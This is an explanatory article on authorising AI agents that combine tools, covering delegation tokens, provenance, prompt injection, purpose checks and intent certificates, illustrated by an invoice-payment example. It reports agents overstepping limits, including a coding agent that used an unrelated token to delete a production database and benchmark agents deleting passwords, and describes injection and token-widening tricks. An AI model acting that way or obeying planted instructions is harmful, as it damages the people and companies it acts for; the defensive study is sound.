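# Authorising AI agents that combine several tools: purpose, time limits, provenance and composition

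## What permission to use a tool leaves undecided

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software. Authorising an agent means deciding what it may do on someone's behalf, and under which conditions. Developers usually start with a list of permitted tools, so that one agent may read files and another may also send mail. But someone who delegates a payment may want the agent to pay only one particular bill, today, into the account the company has on file. An agent that uses only its permitted tools can still pay the wrong bill, on the wrong day, into the wrong account.

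### How a request becomes a series of calls

A tool call is an agent's request for outside software to read, write, send, buy or change something. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the type of value for each field. The model uses the user's request to produce a call in that format, such as the name of a payment tool followed by an amount and an account number. Ordinary code around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next call, and this repeats until the task ends.

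The tools specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside software, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design of the interface to application developers.

When a user hands over a task, nobody has a list of the calls the agent will make. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent may find a file, or switch to another tool, only after it has read some intermediate result. A reviewer can read a conventional program's calls in its code before it runs. With an agent, the user approves a goal, and different routes to that goal involve different files, services and people. An assistant that has to write a report from company records might process them locally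 or send them to a hosted analysis service. Sending them discloses the records to another party, which permission to process them locally does not cover.

### The terms

A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority someone can state and limit. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls it the unit of accountability. Tool access is permission to invoke a tool at all, whatever the arguments or circumstances. A grant is narrower than tool access. It is the part of a user's authority that she delegates to an agent for one task, with its conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a particular operation or of an extension of the grant, as when the user agrees to the assistant's request to pay £520 after all. The enforcement point is the component outside the model that allows or blocks a call before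 it takes effect. It can sit in several places between the model and the service.

A credential is the token or key that a service accepts as proof of permission, and it often carries less detail than the grant. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an ordinary mail permission such as `email.send` has no field for the task, the recipient or the content. Zhou and Zhang illustrate the consequence with a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records that permission accurately, but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. If the mail service receives nothing else, it can validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

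A credential can let an agent do something nobody authorised, as happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which relies on the founder's account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, searched unrelated files and found a token meant for managing web domains. The token carried authority over the company's whole cloud infrastructure. The AI Incident Database attributes this to the hosting provider, whose command-line tokens had no narrower scopes.

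### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder, comes up throughout the work on agents. It means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error.

Complete mediation means that the system checks authority at every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Under this principle, designers should also be sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since.

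A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for the wrong party. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the licence covered that directory, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to indicate which one it was using for each file.

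Agents reproduce the problem on a larger scale. An agent may hold a company's payment credential, act for an employee and read mail from strangers, all in one stretch of text. Surapani and colleagues note that the request that misleads the deputy now arrives inside an email, a document or a tool's output, and that the component it misleads is probabilistic. This attack is usually called prompt injection. The attacker plants text where the model will read it and follow it as an instruction.

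### One invoice, four permitted calls

At 09:00 Maya asks an assistant to pay the March invoice from Orme, a supplier. She tells it to pay once, up to £500, before 17:00, using the bank details in the company's vendor register, and to email a summary to Alice in finance. The assistant has access to tools that read files, mail and the vendor register, send mail, and make payments. Each of the following calls uses one of these tools, with arguments of the right type.

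The assistant opens other suppliers' contracts to find out whether Orme is expensive. The file tool permits this, and a helpful colleague might have done the same. But Maya gave the assistant access to files so it could pay an invoice, and comparing prices uses confidential terms for a different purpose.

The assistant sends the payment at 17:20, with the correct payee, amount and account. Maya's permission expired at 17:00, but the payment credential may well be valid until midnight, because a token's lifetime is separate from a task's.

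The assistant takes the account number from an email saying that Orme has changed banks. The number is well formed, and nothing in it would cause the payment tool to reject it. The problem is its provenance, the record of where a value came from and what it passed through, because Maya named the vendor register as the source. If a fraudster wrote the email, the assistant has been tricked into misusing its authority, like the deputy Hardy describes.

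In the last case, the assistant starts two further agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its work. It gives each of them the invoice and a limit of one payment of up to £500. Each pays £500, which is within its limit, but together they make two payments totalling £1,000, when the original grant allowed one payment of up to £500. Zhou and Zhang describe the same fault with an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. This is a failure of composition, in which the calls together break a rule that each call obeys alone.

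Only the account number example requires an attacker. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed a harmless request when nobody is misleading them. They ran four coding agents on 500 scenarios, about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Across the benchmark, the three products with permissive settings took out-of-scope actions in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, did so in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs. The researchers selected scenarios that contained a temptation, so these rates do not show how often agents exceed requests in everyday work.

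In one set of paired scenarios, the agent Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included a paragraph spelling out what the user consented to, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios when that paragraph was removed. Maya is unlikely to write such a paragraph for every invoice, and even if she did, nothing outside the model would enforce it.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a library that passes the model's calls to the tools, so the framework's default checks matter. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a single-author preprint from June, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three of these code bases: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public source code to answer one narrow question: after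 the model has produced a call, does the framework check the actual argument values against a policy before the call takes effect, and refuse the call if the check fails?

None of the three did so by default. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, generally check that the input has the right shape, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks that record the call, but a callback's return value does not reliably block the call, and developers have to add any human approval step themselves. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes on the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit has coarser controls, a fixed list of actions and a key with limited scope, but within those limits the public code forwards whatever amount, currency or customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine what Stripe's own remote server may check afterwards.

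The audit tested a real LangChain installation, connected to a mock merchant system, with a scripted model output containing a call to change the payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the call and the account changed. A companion demonstration reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex, while for Stripe the only evidence is the code. All three lack the check by default, but the audit does not show what percentage of unauthorised arguments tools accept.

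The percentages in the same preprint measure how often models attempt an unauthorised call under prompt injection, in a sandbox that nothing can leave. When the planted text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task, twelve cheaper models attempted it at an average rate of 60.3% and fifteen flagship models at 18.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The tests were single-turn, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular deployment, but they make it hard to argue that the missing check is harmless because models will not attempt the calls.

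Mellafe Zuvic then routed the same payout call through a small checking program, ScopeGate, which compared the account with a list the operator had written in advance and refused the call. The same comparison would catch the emailed account number in Maya's case. ScopeGate's published algorithm checks the tool, the listed arguments, the size of the payment and whether the call includes an identifier to guard against repeats. It doesn't check a deadline or a running total, so the payment at 17:20 would go through, and so would two payments of £500 if each had its own identifier.

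In a second study, *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol. They found no built-in authorisation in any of the three frameworks. The protocol was better because it ties each token to one server, but it does not require authority to narrow as one agent passes it to the next. The study gives modest support to the June audit, since the two overlap only on LangGraph and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells controls of this kind.

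In the frameworks' defence, none of them is presented as an authorisation system, and the developer who connects a payment tool is responsible for guarding it. Both studies accept this description. Neither measured how many developers add the guard, so the finding covers what a developer gets without further work and is not firm evidence about agents in use.

### Authority and information travel separately

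A guard on the payment tool needs two histories for each call, which Surapani and colleagues draw as two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. Here, authority passes from Maya and her company to the assistant, then to a sub-agent, and then to the payment service. The information graph, or provenance graph, records where content came from and where it can flow, for example from an email into the model's text and then into the account field of a payment.

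The two graphs meet at the tool call. The first determines what authority is available for the call, and the second determines whether the content that prompted it or filled in its arguments should be allowed to do so. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by seven items that cover both, and the table fills them in for the emailed account number.

| Item | Maya's case |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Maya, her company, the assistant |
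| Operation | Make a payment |
| Target | The payment service |
| Arguments | £500 and an account number |
| Delegated scope | Orme's March invoice, once, up to £500, account from the vendor register |
| Time and session | 14:00, same task, nothing paid yet |
| Provenance | Account number from an email |

A check of tool access uses little more than the operation. A check of the delegation graph covers more but still detects no fault, because Maya did authorise this assistant to pay this supplier this amount at this hour. The fault appears only when the last row is compared with the scope. In the 17:20 payment, by contrast, every value has a proper source but the authority has lapsed. With the two sub-agents, the delegation graph branches, and the branches together exceed the bounds that each one respects. The contracts involve both graphs, because the assistant first reads them for a purpose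 outside the grant and their prices may then flow into the summary for Alice.

Maya's assistant has to read untrusted information without taking authority from it, although it would be simpler to merge the two or to bar untrusted information altogether. If whatever the assistant reads could authorise a payment, anyone with her email address could spend her company's money. But the assistant also needs information from outside, such as an invoice that Orme has emailed. The email may supply the invoice number, but only the register may supply the account. A system can track such differences by attaching labels that stay with the data from step to step. Rajani, Garg and Rezk treated the relation between the two kinds of history formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They gave the first formal definition, for programs in a model language,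 of freedom from confused-deputy attacks, and compared it with information-flow integrity, the property that untrusted input does not affect trusted results.

Surapani and colleagues describe what happens when a system loses track of both. A user authorises an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the sub-agent calls the payment service with a valid credential. The service authenticates the sub-agent and makes the payment, because the call contains nothing that links it to the email or to the user's request for a summary.

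## How a grant is written and passed from agent to agent

Maya's request to pay the Orme invoice was a couple of sentences long. Before software can compare a call with her request, a person or a program has to turn the request into a record with separate fields. That record then has to reach the component that checks the call.

### Maya's grant as a record

| Field | Maya's grant |
|---|---|
| Principal | Maya, for her company |
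| Agent | The assistant |
| Purpose | Settle Orme's March invoice and inform finance |
| Operations and arguments | Read the invoice and Orme's register entry; pay Orme up to £500; email a summary to Alice |
| Expiry | 17:00 today |
| Permitted sources | Account number from the vendor register only |
| Number of uses | One payment, one email |

Maya never said which files the assistant may open, and "one email" is an interpretation of her request for a summary. Whoever writes the record decides such points for her. No later check will catch a mistake here, because those checks compare calls with the record, not with what Maya meant. Zhou and Zhang therefore separate writing down the user's authorisation correctly from preserving it while the agent runs. They recommend that the system show the user the limits clearly and keep the version she approved.

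Some systems have a model write the grant. In one that Zhou and Zhang mention, a program selects each token's permissions by how closely they match the meaning of the task. Cryptography can stop later agents from widening those permissions, but it cannot correct an initial selection that was too broad.

### What OAuth tokens keep of the record

OAuth, a standard from 2012, lets an application use a service on someone's behalf without holding that person's password. An authorisation server issues the application a token, which the service accepts as a credential. In ordinary OAuth, the permission is a scope, a short string such as `email.send` that stands for a category of operations.

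The Rich Authorization Requests standard (2023) lets a token contain a structured object instead of a plain string, so a company and a payment service could agree on fields for the payee, the account and the amount. For delegation, the Token Exchange standard (2020) lets an agent exchange its token at the authorisation server for a narrower one, which can also list the agents that previously held the authority.

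Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, argues that Rich Authorization Requests describe a permission in detail but give its holder no way to produce a narrower version. Token Exchange does produce one, but every agent has to contact the server each time it delegates. Its list of earlier agents is also only informational, so a service cannot use it to verify that each step narrowed the authority. Niyikiza proposes an attenuating token, which any service can check against the issuer's public key and from which the holder can derive a narrower token without contacting anyone.

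The table sets Maya's record against the four mechanisms.

| Field | OAuth scope | Rich Authorization Request | Token Exchange | Attenuating token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Usually | Usually | Yes | Not in the core format |
| Agent | As a client application | As a client application | Yes, with earlier agents | As a public key |
| Purpose | No | Only in a custom field | No | No |
| Operations | By category | Yes | As in the token issued | Tool by tool |
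| Arguments | No | Yes, in agreed fields | As in the token issued | Yes, with fixed rules for narrowing |
| Expiry | The token's own | The token's own | The new token's own | Never later than the parent token's |
| Permitted sources | No | Only in a custom field | No | No, only permitted values |
| Number of uses | No | Only in a custom field | No | No |

A custom field helps only if the service acts on it. Niyikiza allows issuers to add extra fields to an attenuating token, but requires the enforcement point to ignore any it does not recognise. An issuer could write "settle Orme's March invoice" in a field that the payment service does not recognise, and the text would arrive intact but would not affect whether the service allowed a payment.

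The authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol is in the same category as ordinary scopes. According to Zhou and Zhang, it builds on OAuth 2.1 and standardises endpoint authentication and coarse-grained scopes. The protocol ties each token to one server, so an assistant that reaches its payment tool this way can prove that it may use that server, but the £500 limit, the register and the single payment have to be enforced elsewhere. Attenuating tokens would not work with the protocol automatically either, because Niyikiza's draft does not specify how a chain of tokens reaches the service.

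### The status of the proposal

The specification for the attenuating token is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth. It is not a standard, and the IETF says drafts should be cited only as work in progress. The current version, dated 15 June 2026, is an individual submission and expires on 17 December. "Standards Track" on its first page is the status its author, Niyikiza, intends for it. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which develops the reference implementation.

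The field is unsettled, with several competing drafts. *Agent Delegation Chain* (IETF, 2026), another Internet-Draft, shares Niyikiza's approach and aims to converge with it. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) keeps to existing mechanisms and narrows an agent's authority through Token Exchange. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) also reuses existing fields, with `act` for the agent and `sub` for the principal. Niyikiza deliberately omits `sub` because nothing in the chain would stop a delegating agent from entering any name there.

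The main disagreement is over whether each delegation should go through a server. Niyikiza argues that it shouldn't, because agents make calls in quick succession, across organisations and sometimes with poor connectivity, so a server involved in every step becomes a bottleneck. The drawback of working offline is that the issuer has no record of the tokens derived from those it issued, and the draft leaves the revocation of individual tokens to other documents.

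### From the assistant to the payment service

Suppose the assistant hands the payment to a sub-agent, which then calls the payment service. The delegation begins with the assistant's own token. The assistant has a pair of keys: a private key with which it signs, and a public key that lets others check its signatures. It sends the authorisation server its public key and a list of the tools and arguments it wants. The server may grant less than the assistant requested. It writes the assistant's public key into a token and signs the token with its own private key. For the payment tool, the permission might look like this:

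```json
"make_payment": {
  "payee":   { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "Orme" },
  "account": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "12345678" },
  "invoice": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "March" },
  "amount":  { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 500 }
}
```

The token has no field for permitted sources, but whoever prepares the request can look up Orme's account number in the vendor register and enter it as the only acceptable value. A different account number taken from an email then fails. This works because the right number exists before the task starts. The summary for Alice hasn't been written at that point, so the mail tool's text argument needs a wildcard, which accepts any text, including another supplier's confidential prices.

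Once a tool has at least one constraint, the enforcement point must refuse any call that includes an argument the token does not name or omits one that it does name. If the issuer constrains the payment tool's amount but forgets that the tool also accepts a currency, a call that sets the amount to 500 and the currency to dollars fails. A tool listed with no constraints accepts any arguments, so an issuer who lists the file tool that way lets the assistant read every contract the tool can reach.

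Maya need not appear in this exchange. The draft's sample request uses an OAuth flow in which the client authenticates as itself, and Niyikiza expects other mechanisms to have already established identity and consent.

#### Deriving the narrower token

The assistant now creates a token for the sub-agent on its own machine.

| | Assistant's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Authorisation server | Assistant |
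| Tied to the key of | Assistant | Sub-agent |
| Tools | Files, mail, register, payment | Payment |
| Amount | £0 to £500 | Exactly £500 |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 14:10 |
| Depth and maximum depth | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Hash of parent token | None | Hash of the assistant's token |

Depth counts how many times agents have passed the authority on. The sub-agent's depth is 1 and the limit is 1, so it cannot delegate further. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the assistant's token, and it ties the new token to that one parent.

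The central rule concerns the set of calls that each token permits. If C(T) stands for all the combinations of tool and arguments that token T authorises, the sub-agent's token must satisfy

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

so that every call the child token allows is one the parent token allows too. A computer cannot check this by listing the calls, since there may be infinitely many. It compares the constraints instead, using a rule for each type. An exact value is narrower than a range if it lies inside the range. A list of permitted values is narrower than another if it is a subset, and a list of forbidden values is narrower if it forbids everything the parent forbids. The enforcement point rejects any pairing for which the draft has no rule.

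The child must also keep exactly the same argument names when the parent has constraints. Dropping `account` from the list would produce calls without an account, and adding `currency` would produce calls with an extra argument, neither of which the parent permits.

The choice of constraint language matters because a condition can look narrower without being narrower. In the first version of the draft, from March, Niyikiza also allowed conditions written in CEL, a small expression language. Suppose the parent's condition is `amount <= 500` and an agent appends `&& payee == "Orme" || true`. CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the whole condition is always true and the agent can pay anyone any amount. Niyikiza guarded against this in the March version by requiring brackets around every clause. In the June version, Niyikiza dropped CEL from the core, along with text patterns, regular expressions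 and general negation, and kept nine simpler types. Niyikiza describes the narrowing rule as the novel part of the design, and its formal verification was still in progress in June.

#### Proving possession of the key

A token that works for anyone who has a copy is risky in an agent system, because tokens pass through model inputs, tool results and messages that other components can read. Each attenuating token is therefore tied to its holder's key. For every call, the sub-agent signs a short statement containing a fresh identifier, the time, the identifier of its token, the tool and the full arguments. Someone who copies the token cannot produce this signature without the private key.

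Neil Madden asked on the OAuth mailing list what prevents a sub-agent from using the assistant's broader token, since the sub-agent receives both tokens and the parent remains valid after the child is derived. Niyikiza, who appears there as Niki (2026), replied that a call requires a signature from the holder of the key named in the last token of the chain. To present the assistant's token by itself, the sub-agent would need the assistant's private key. The parent stays valid on purpose, so that an assistant can delegate to several sub-agents and keep working.

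That answer holds as long as the agents keep their keys separate, and the draft leaves whoever deploys the agents to generate and store the keys. The signature also doesn't help when an email has misled the model, because the sub-agent's software will still put a genuine signature on the call the model produces.

#### Checking the chain

The payment service receives both tokens, the signed statement and the call. In this example it is also the enforcement point, and it carries out these checks in order, refusing the call if any of them fails:

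1. It rejects tokens that are too large and any chain that contains the same token identifier twice.
2. It checks the signature on the assistant's token with the authorisation server's public key, which it has stored in advance. It also confirms that this token is at depth 0 and has not expired.
3. It checks the signature on the sub-agent's token with the public key named in the assistant's token. The depth must have risen by exactly one, the expiry must be no later, every tool and constraint must be at least as narrow, and the hash must match the assistant's token.
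4. It compares the call with the sub-agent's token. The payment tool must be on the list and every argument must satisfy its constraint.
5. It checks the sub-agent's signature on the statement, confirms that the tool and arguments in the statement match the call, and compares the time with its own clock. The recommended tolerance is 30 seconds either way.

None of these steps requires contact with the authorisation server. For a payment, the service must also store the identifier of each statement it accepts, so that an eavesdropper cannot submit the same one again. The sub-agent can still pay twice, however, by signing a new request with a new identifier.

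The hash in step 3 stops a sub-agent's token from being used with the wrong parent token. Suppose the assistant also holds a token from Maya's colleague Tom for the same supplier, with the same limits. The assistant derives the sub-agent's token from Maya's grant, but someone presents it with Tom's token. Without the hash, the signature, depth, expiry and constraint checks could all pass, and the records would attribute the payment to Tom's task. The service refuses the request because the hash does not match Tom's token.

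Presenting the whole chain also reduces privacy, because the tokens are signed but not encrypted. The payment service can read the assistant's token and see that the assistant may email Alice, and which files it may open.

### Macaroons, AIP and SUDP

Tokens that their holders can narrow predate AI agents. Niyikiza's draft traces its token design to macaroons, which carry conditions called caveats. The issuer of a macaroon computes a tag from a secret key. To add a caveat, the holder computes a new tag from the old one and the text of the caveat, then passes on the new tag without the old one. The recipient cannot recover the old tag, so it cannot remove the caveat. A service that has the secret key checks the macaroon by repeating the calculation from the start and comparing the result with the tag it received.

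Macaroons thus have a protection that attenuating tokens lack, as Niki acknowledged in reply to Madden. The recipient of a narrowed Macaroon never holds the broader one, whereas the recipient of an attenuating token can read its parent and lacks only the key needed to use it. But anyone who copies a Macaroon can use it, and, as the September *Agent Delegation Chain* draft points out, every service that verifies Macaroons must hold the key that creates them. This may be acceptable within one company, but if Maya's company pays through an outside bank, the bank would need a key that also lets it issue the company's tokens. Biscuit, a successor to Macaroons, avoids this with public-key signatures, but each verifier must run a small logic engine to evaluate its policies.

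Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that tie authority more closely to a single operation. One of them, AIP, uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to specific invocations. In Maya's case, the credential would cover only this payment to this account, so a misled agent could do less with it than with a token covering any amount up to £500. Someone still has to create the credential once the details are known, and if the assistant chooses those details wrongly, the credential will authorise the wrong payment.

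SUDP keeps the service's credential away from the agent. The user approves a description of the operation in a standard form, and a custodian, a separate program that holds the credential, validates the grant and carries out the matching operation. The assistant could ask for the Orme payment but would never possess the payment key. If PocketOS had kept all its broad tokens with a custodian, its coding agent could not have picked one up from an unrelated file. However, the custodian becomes a valuable target for attackers, and every operation has to pass through it.

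An attenuating token suits a task with several delegations, where the limits are known in advance but the exact calls are not. SUDP suits a payment that Maya can review and approve as it stands. The two could work together if the custodian checked a chain of tokens before using the credential it holds. Neither Niyikiza nor Zhou and Zhang test this combination.

### Restrictions lost in translation

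A restriction is lost if any component converts it into a format that cannot express it, however well the token is designed. The mail system that could deliver Alice's summary to Bob lost its limits on recipient and content this way, when the policy was converted into a credential.

Zhou and Zhang write the requirement that this system violates as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved. M(P) consists of the credentials and component-enforced rules that the system uses to implement P. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow, whether or not any agent ever causes them. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Real effects are concrete operations, such as a request to a mail server, while policies use terms such as "Alice" and "the summary", so the function α translates the effects into the policy's terms. In words, the controls must allow only effects that the user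 approved.

In the mail example, P permits one effect, written as (summary, Alice). M(P) consists of a credential for `email.send` and a mail service that checks only that credential. E(M(P)) therefore contains every message the service would deliver, and α maps each message to a pair of content and recipient. One of these pairs is (summary, Bob), which is not in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent writes only to Alice, so a test of the agent's behaviour could miss the fault.

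Restricting the recipient to Alice helps but does not satisfy the condition, because the controls would still allow any text to be sent to her, while the policy allows only the summary. An attenuating token can close this gap once the summary exists. The assistant replaces the wildcard on the text with the summary's exact wording and gives the narrower token to a sub-agent that sends the mail. The sub-agent can then send only that text, and only to Alice. The remaining risk lies with the assistant, which chose the wording and still holds the broader token.

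A program can check the condition only under assumptions that Zhou and Zhang set out. The policy and the tool descriptions must use a language simple enough for the program to decide the comparison. The controls must cover every route to the outside world. The translation α must not miss any effect. If Alice's address forwards to a mailing list, a translation based only on the address field will give one recipient when there are many. Niyikiza's draft also depends on correct translation, because it makes the tool responsible for resolving an argument to the right resource.

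Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts, which state explicitly what a tool may read, send and change, and to whom it may send data. A contract would have to be updated whenever the tool's effects change. For example, a summarising tool that begins to forward its input to an outside company has a new effect, even if its name and arguments stay the same.

The condition is also deliberately one-sided. A system that blocks every message satisfies it but is useless, so the condition must be paired with a measure of whether the agent can still do its work. For a rule such as "pay once", the two sets must contain whole histories of calls, because each payment is acceptable on its own.

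### What a valid chain proves

When the payment service accepts the chain, it has good evidence that the authorisation server issued the original authority, that the holder of the assistant's key passed part of that authority, and nothing beyond it, to the holder of the sub-agent's key, and that the holder of the sub-agent's key signed this call with these arguments.

The chain shows which key delegated what to which other key. Whoever runs the system has to connect each key to Maya, her company or a particular program. All of the evidence also depends on the authorisation server, because chains still pass every check if the server issues too broad a token or loses its signing key.

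A chain is also a single line from the issuer to the agent making the call, but Surapani and colleagues note that delegation among several agents can branch and merge. If a payment needs both Maya's authority and a separate approval from finance, one chain cannot combine the two. Niyikiza's draft leaves approvals to later extensions.

The chain also doesn't show why the agent made the call. Suppose Maya's company had given the assistant a token for paying any of its 200 registered suppliers, and an email led the assistant to pay the wrong one. The assistant could derive a token for exactly that supplier, account and amount. Each constraint would be narrower than its parent's and every signature would be valid, even though the payment had nothing to do with the invoice Maya asked the assistant to settle. Niyikiza acknowledges that a misdirected agent in the middle of a chain can narrow authority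 in a way that serves an attacker. To refuse the payment, the service would have to compare it with Maya's task, but the token has no field for the task.

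## Checking that a call serves the authorised purpose

Some databases support purpose-based access control, in which an administrator labels data with the purposes for which people may and may not use it, and each query comes with a declared purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes early systems that enforced such labels by attaching conditions to users' roles and by modifying queries. If Maya's company reserved its contract prices for purchasing decisions, a query made for payment could return a contract's payment terms but not its prices.

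The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a similar idea to personal data. Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes. Because organisations may put data to new uses that are compatible with the original purpose, somebody has to judge which uses are compatible. Any rule about purpose raises the same difficulty, although the GDPR itself would rarely apply to the contracts in Maya's case, since most prices in a supplier's contract are not personal data.

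In a conventional application, a developer or an employee decides what each query is for. An agent chooses its own queries, and any purpose it declares is itself model output. When Maya's assistant opens other suppliers' contracts, it could label the query "settle Orme's March invoice" in good faith, because it is checking whether the invoice is reasonable. The purpose therefore has to come from Maya's request, and a component outside the model has to compare each call with that purpose.

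### Rules written before the agent reads untrusted text

A system can turn the user's request into rules before it reads any text from outside the user and her company. Conseca, a research system that Zhou and Zhang survey, derives its policy from context designated as trusted. Progent, another system in their survey, checks conditions on each tool call and requires approval before the policy can expand.

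In Maya's case, the inputs would be her request and perhaps the company's list of suppliers. The resulting rules might let the file tool open only Orme's March invoice and let the register tool look up only Orme. If the assistant tries to open another supplier's contract, a program compares the file name with the rule and refuses. An instruction in an email to read the contracts cannot change the outcome, because the rules existed before the assistant opened the email.

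These rules can still be wrong. If the program that writes them allows "any file in the suppliers folder", the agent can access the contracts again. The rules are also limited to what the program can observe, such as file names and amounts, so somebody has to express "only to settle the invoice" in those terms.

They can also be too narrow. Orme's invoice might refer to a purchase order that Maya never mentioned, and the assistant might need it to confirm the amount. Under Progent's approach, someone has to approve the addition. This protects the other contracts, but it interrupts Maya for a document she would probably have included if she had thought of it.

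### Asking whether a call contributes to the task

Task Shield is more flexible because it uses a judge to check whether a call contributes to the user's task. The judge takes the request and the proposed call as inputs and needs no list of permitted files, so it could accept the purchase order even if nobody had anticipated it. It should also reject an emailed instruction to send every contract to a stranger, since that would not help settle Orme's invoice.

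The contracts are a harder case for the judge. Comparing Orme's prices with those of its competitors might help Maya decide whether to pay, so a judge could reasonably conclude that reading the contracts serves the task. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield's test as a test of relevance, not an independent grant of authority. A call can be useful to Maya and still use confidential information she never meant the assistant to open. The judge is therefore more useful as an additional check on calls the rules already permit than as a replacement for the rules.

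### A certificate for each request

Zhu and Wang propose a gateway, a program that every call to the company's software must pass through. It builds on OpenPort, an earlier design of theirs that enforces the company's ordinary permissions and can hold risky changes as drafts for a person to review. For each request, the gateway issues an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what that request allows. The certificate can narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them.

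The gateway derives the certificate from the message that the authenticated user sent. Attachments, web pages, tool results, the agent's earlier replies and its memory may influence the agent's plans, but the gateway does not treat them as part of the request. Fixed rules, a language model or a combination of the two can interpret the message. For the reading part of Maya's request, the certificate might include these fields:

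```json
"intentClasses": ["read", "summarize"],
"deniedIntentClasses": ["create", "update", "delete", "export", "admin"],
"resourceBounds": { "records": ["orme-invoice-march", "orme-register-entry"] },
"effectBounds": { "allowExport": false, "allowMutation": false },
"confidence": 0.86,
"expiresAt": "17:00"
```

The full design also ties the certificate to one user, application, session and message, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. Its ten classes of action do not include payment, so Maya's company would have to add it. Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each step of a compound request, because a single broad one would let the agent make changes while it is still searching. Maya's request would need three certificates, one each for reading, the payment and the email.

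The gateway uses the certificate twice. It first removes unneeded tools from the list that the model receives, so during the reading step the assistant would see the file and register tools but not the payment tool. When the model proposes a call, the gateway then checks whether

Class(t) ⊆ I⁺, Class(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅, B_R(x) = 1 and B_E(ê) = 1

Here t is the tool, x is its arguments and ê is the gateway's estimate of what the call will do. I⁺ and I⁻ are the allowed and denied classes. B_R and B_E check the resources and the effect against the certificate's bounds. All four conditions must hold.

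A call to open another supplier's contract satisfies the conditions on class because reading is allowed, and it passes the test of effect because it changes nothing. It fails only because the certificate's list of resources names two documents, and this contract is not one of them. If the list had said "supplier records" instead, the call would have passed.

If a call fails the check, the gateway refuses it or asks the user to clarify. A call that passes may run at once, but the gateway can also turn it into a draft, preview its effects or ask for confirmation. The gateway never immediately runs a call that it classifies as high-risk or that rests on an uncertain interpretation of the request. A payment would presumably be high-risk, so Maya should expect to confirm it.

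#### What the design guarantees

As long as every call goes through the gateway, a certificate cannot allow anything the company's permissions forbid. This holds even if an attacker has taken over the model that writes the certificates, because the gateway checks the company's permissions separately.

Maya also needs the assistant to stay within her request, and that depends on two further conditions. One is that the certificate must be at least as narrow as a correct reading of the request. If C stands for the certificate and u for the correct reading, then

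allowed(C) ⊆ allowed(u) and denied(C) ⊇ denied(u)

and any resource or effect that falls within the certificate's bounds must also fall within those of the correct reading. The other condition is that a call must not do more than the gateway estimated. Zhu and Wang prove that an executed call stays within the request when both conditions hold. Nothing in the gateway ensures that they do, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

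### How the certificates performed

Zhu and Wang first tested the components with twelve scripted tasks, seven of which contained an attack or an ambiguous request.

| Protection | Unsafe actions executed, out of 7 | Unneeded high-risk tools shown, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 7 | 33 |
| OpenPort alone | 1 | 33 |
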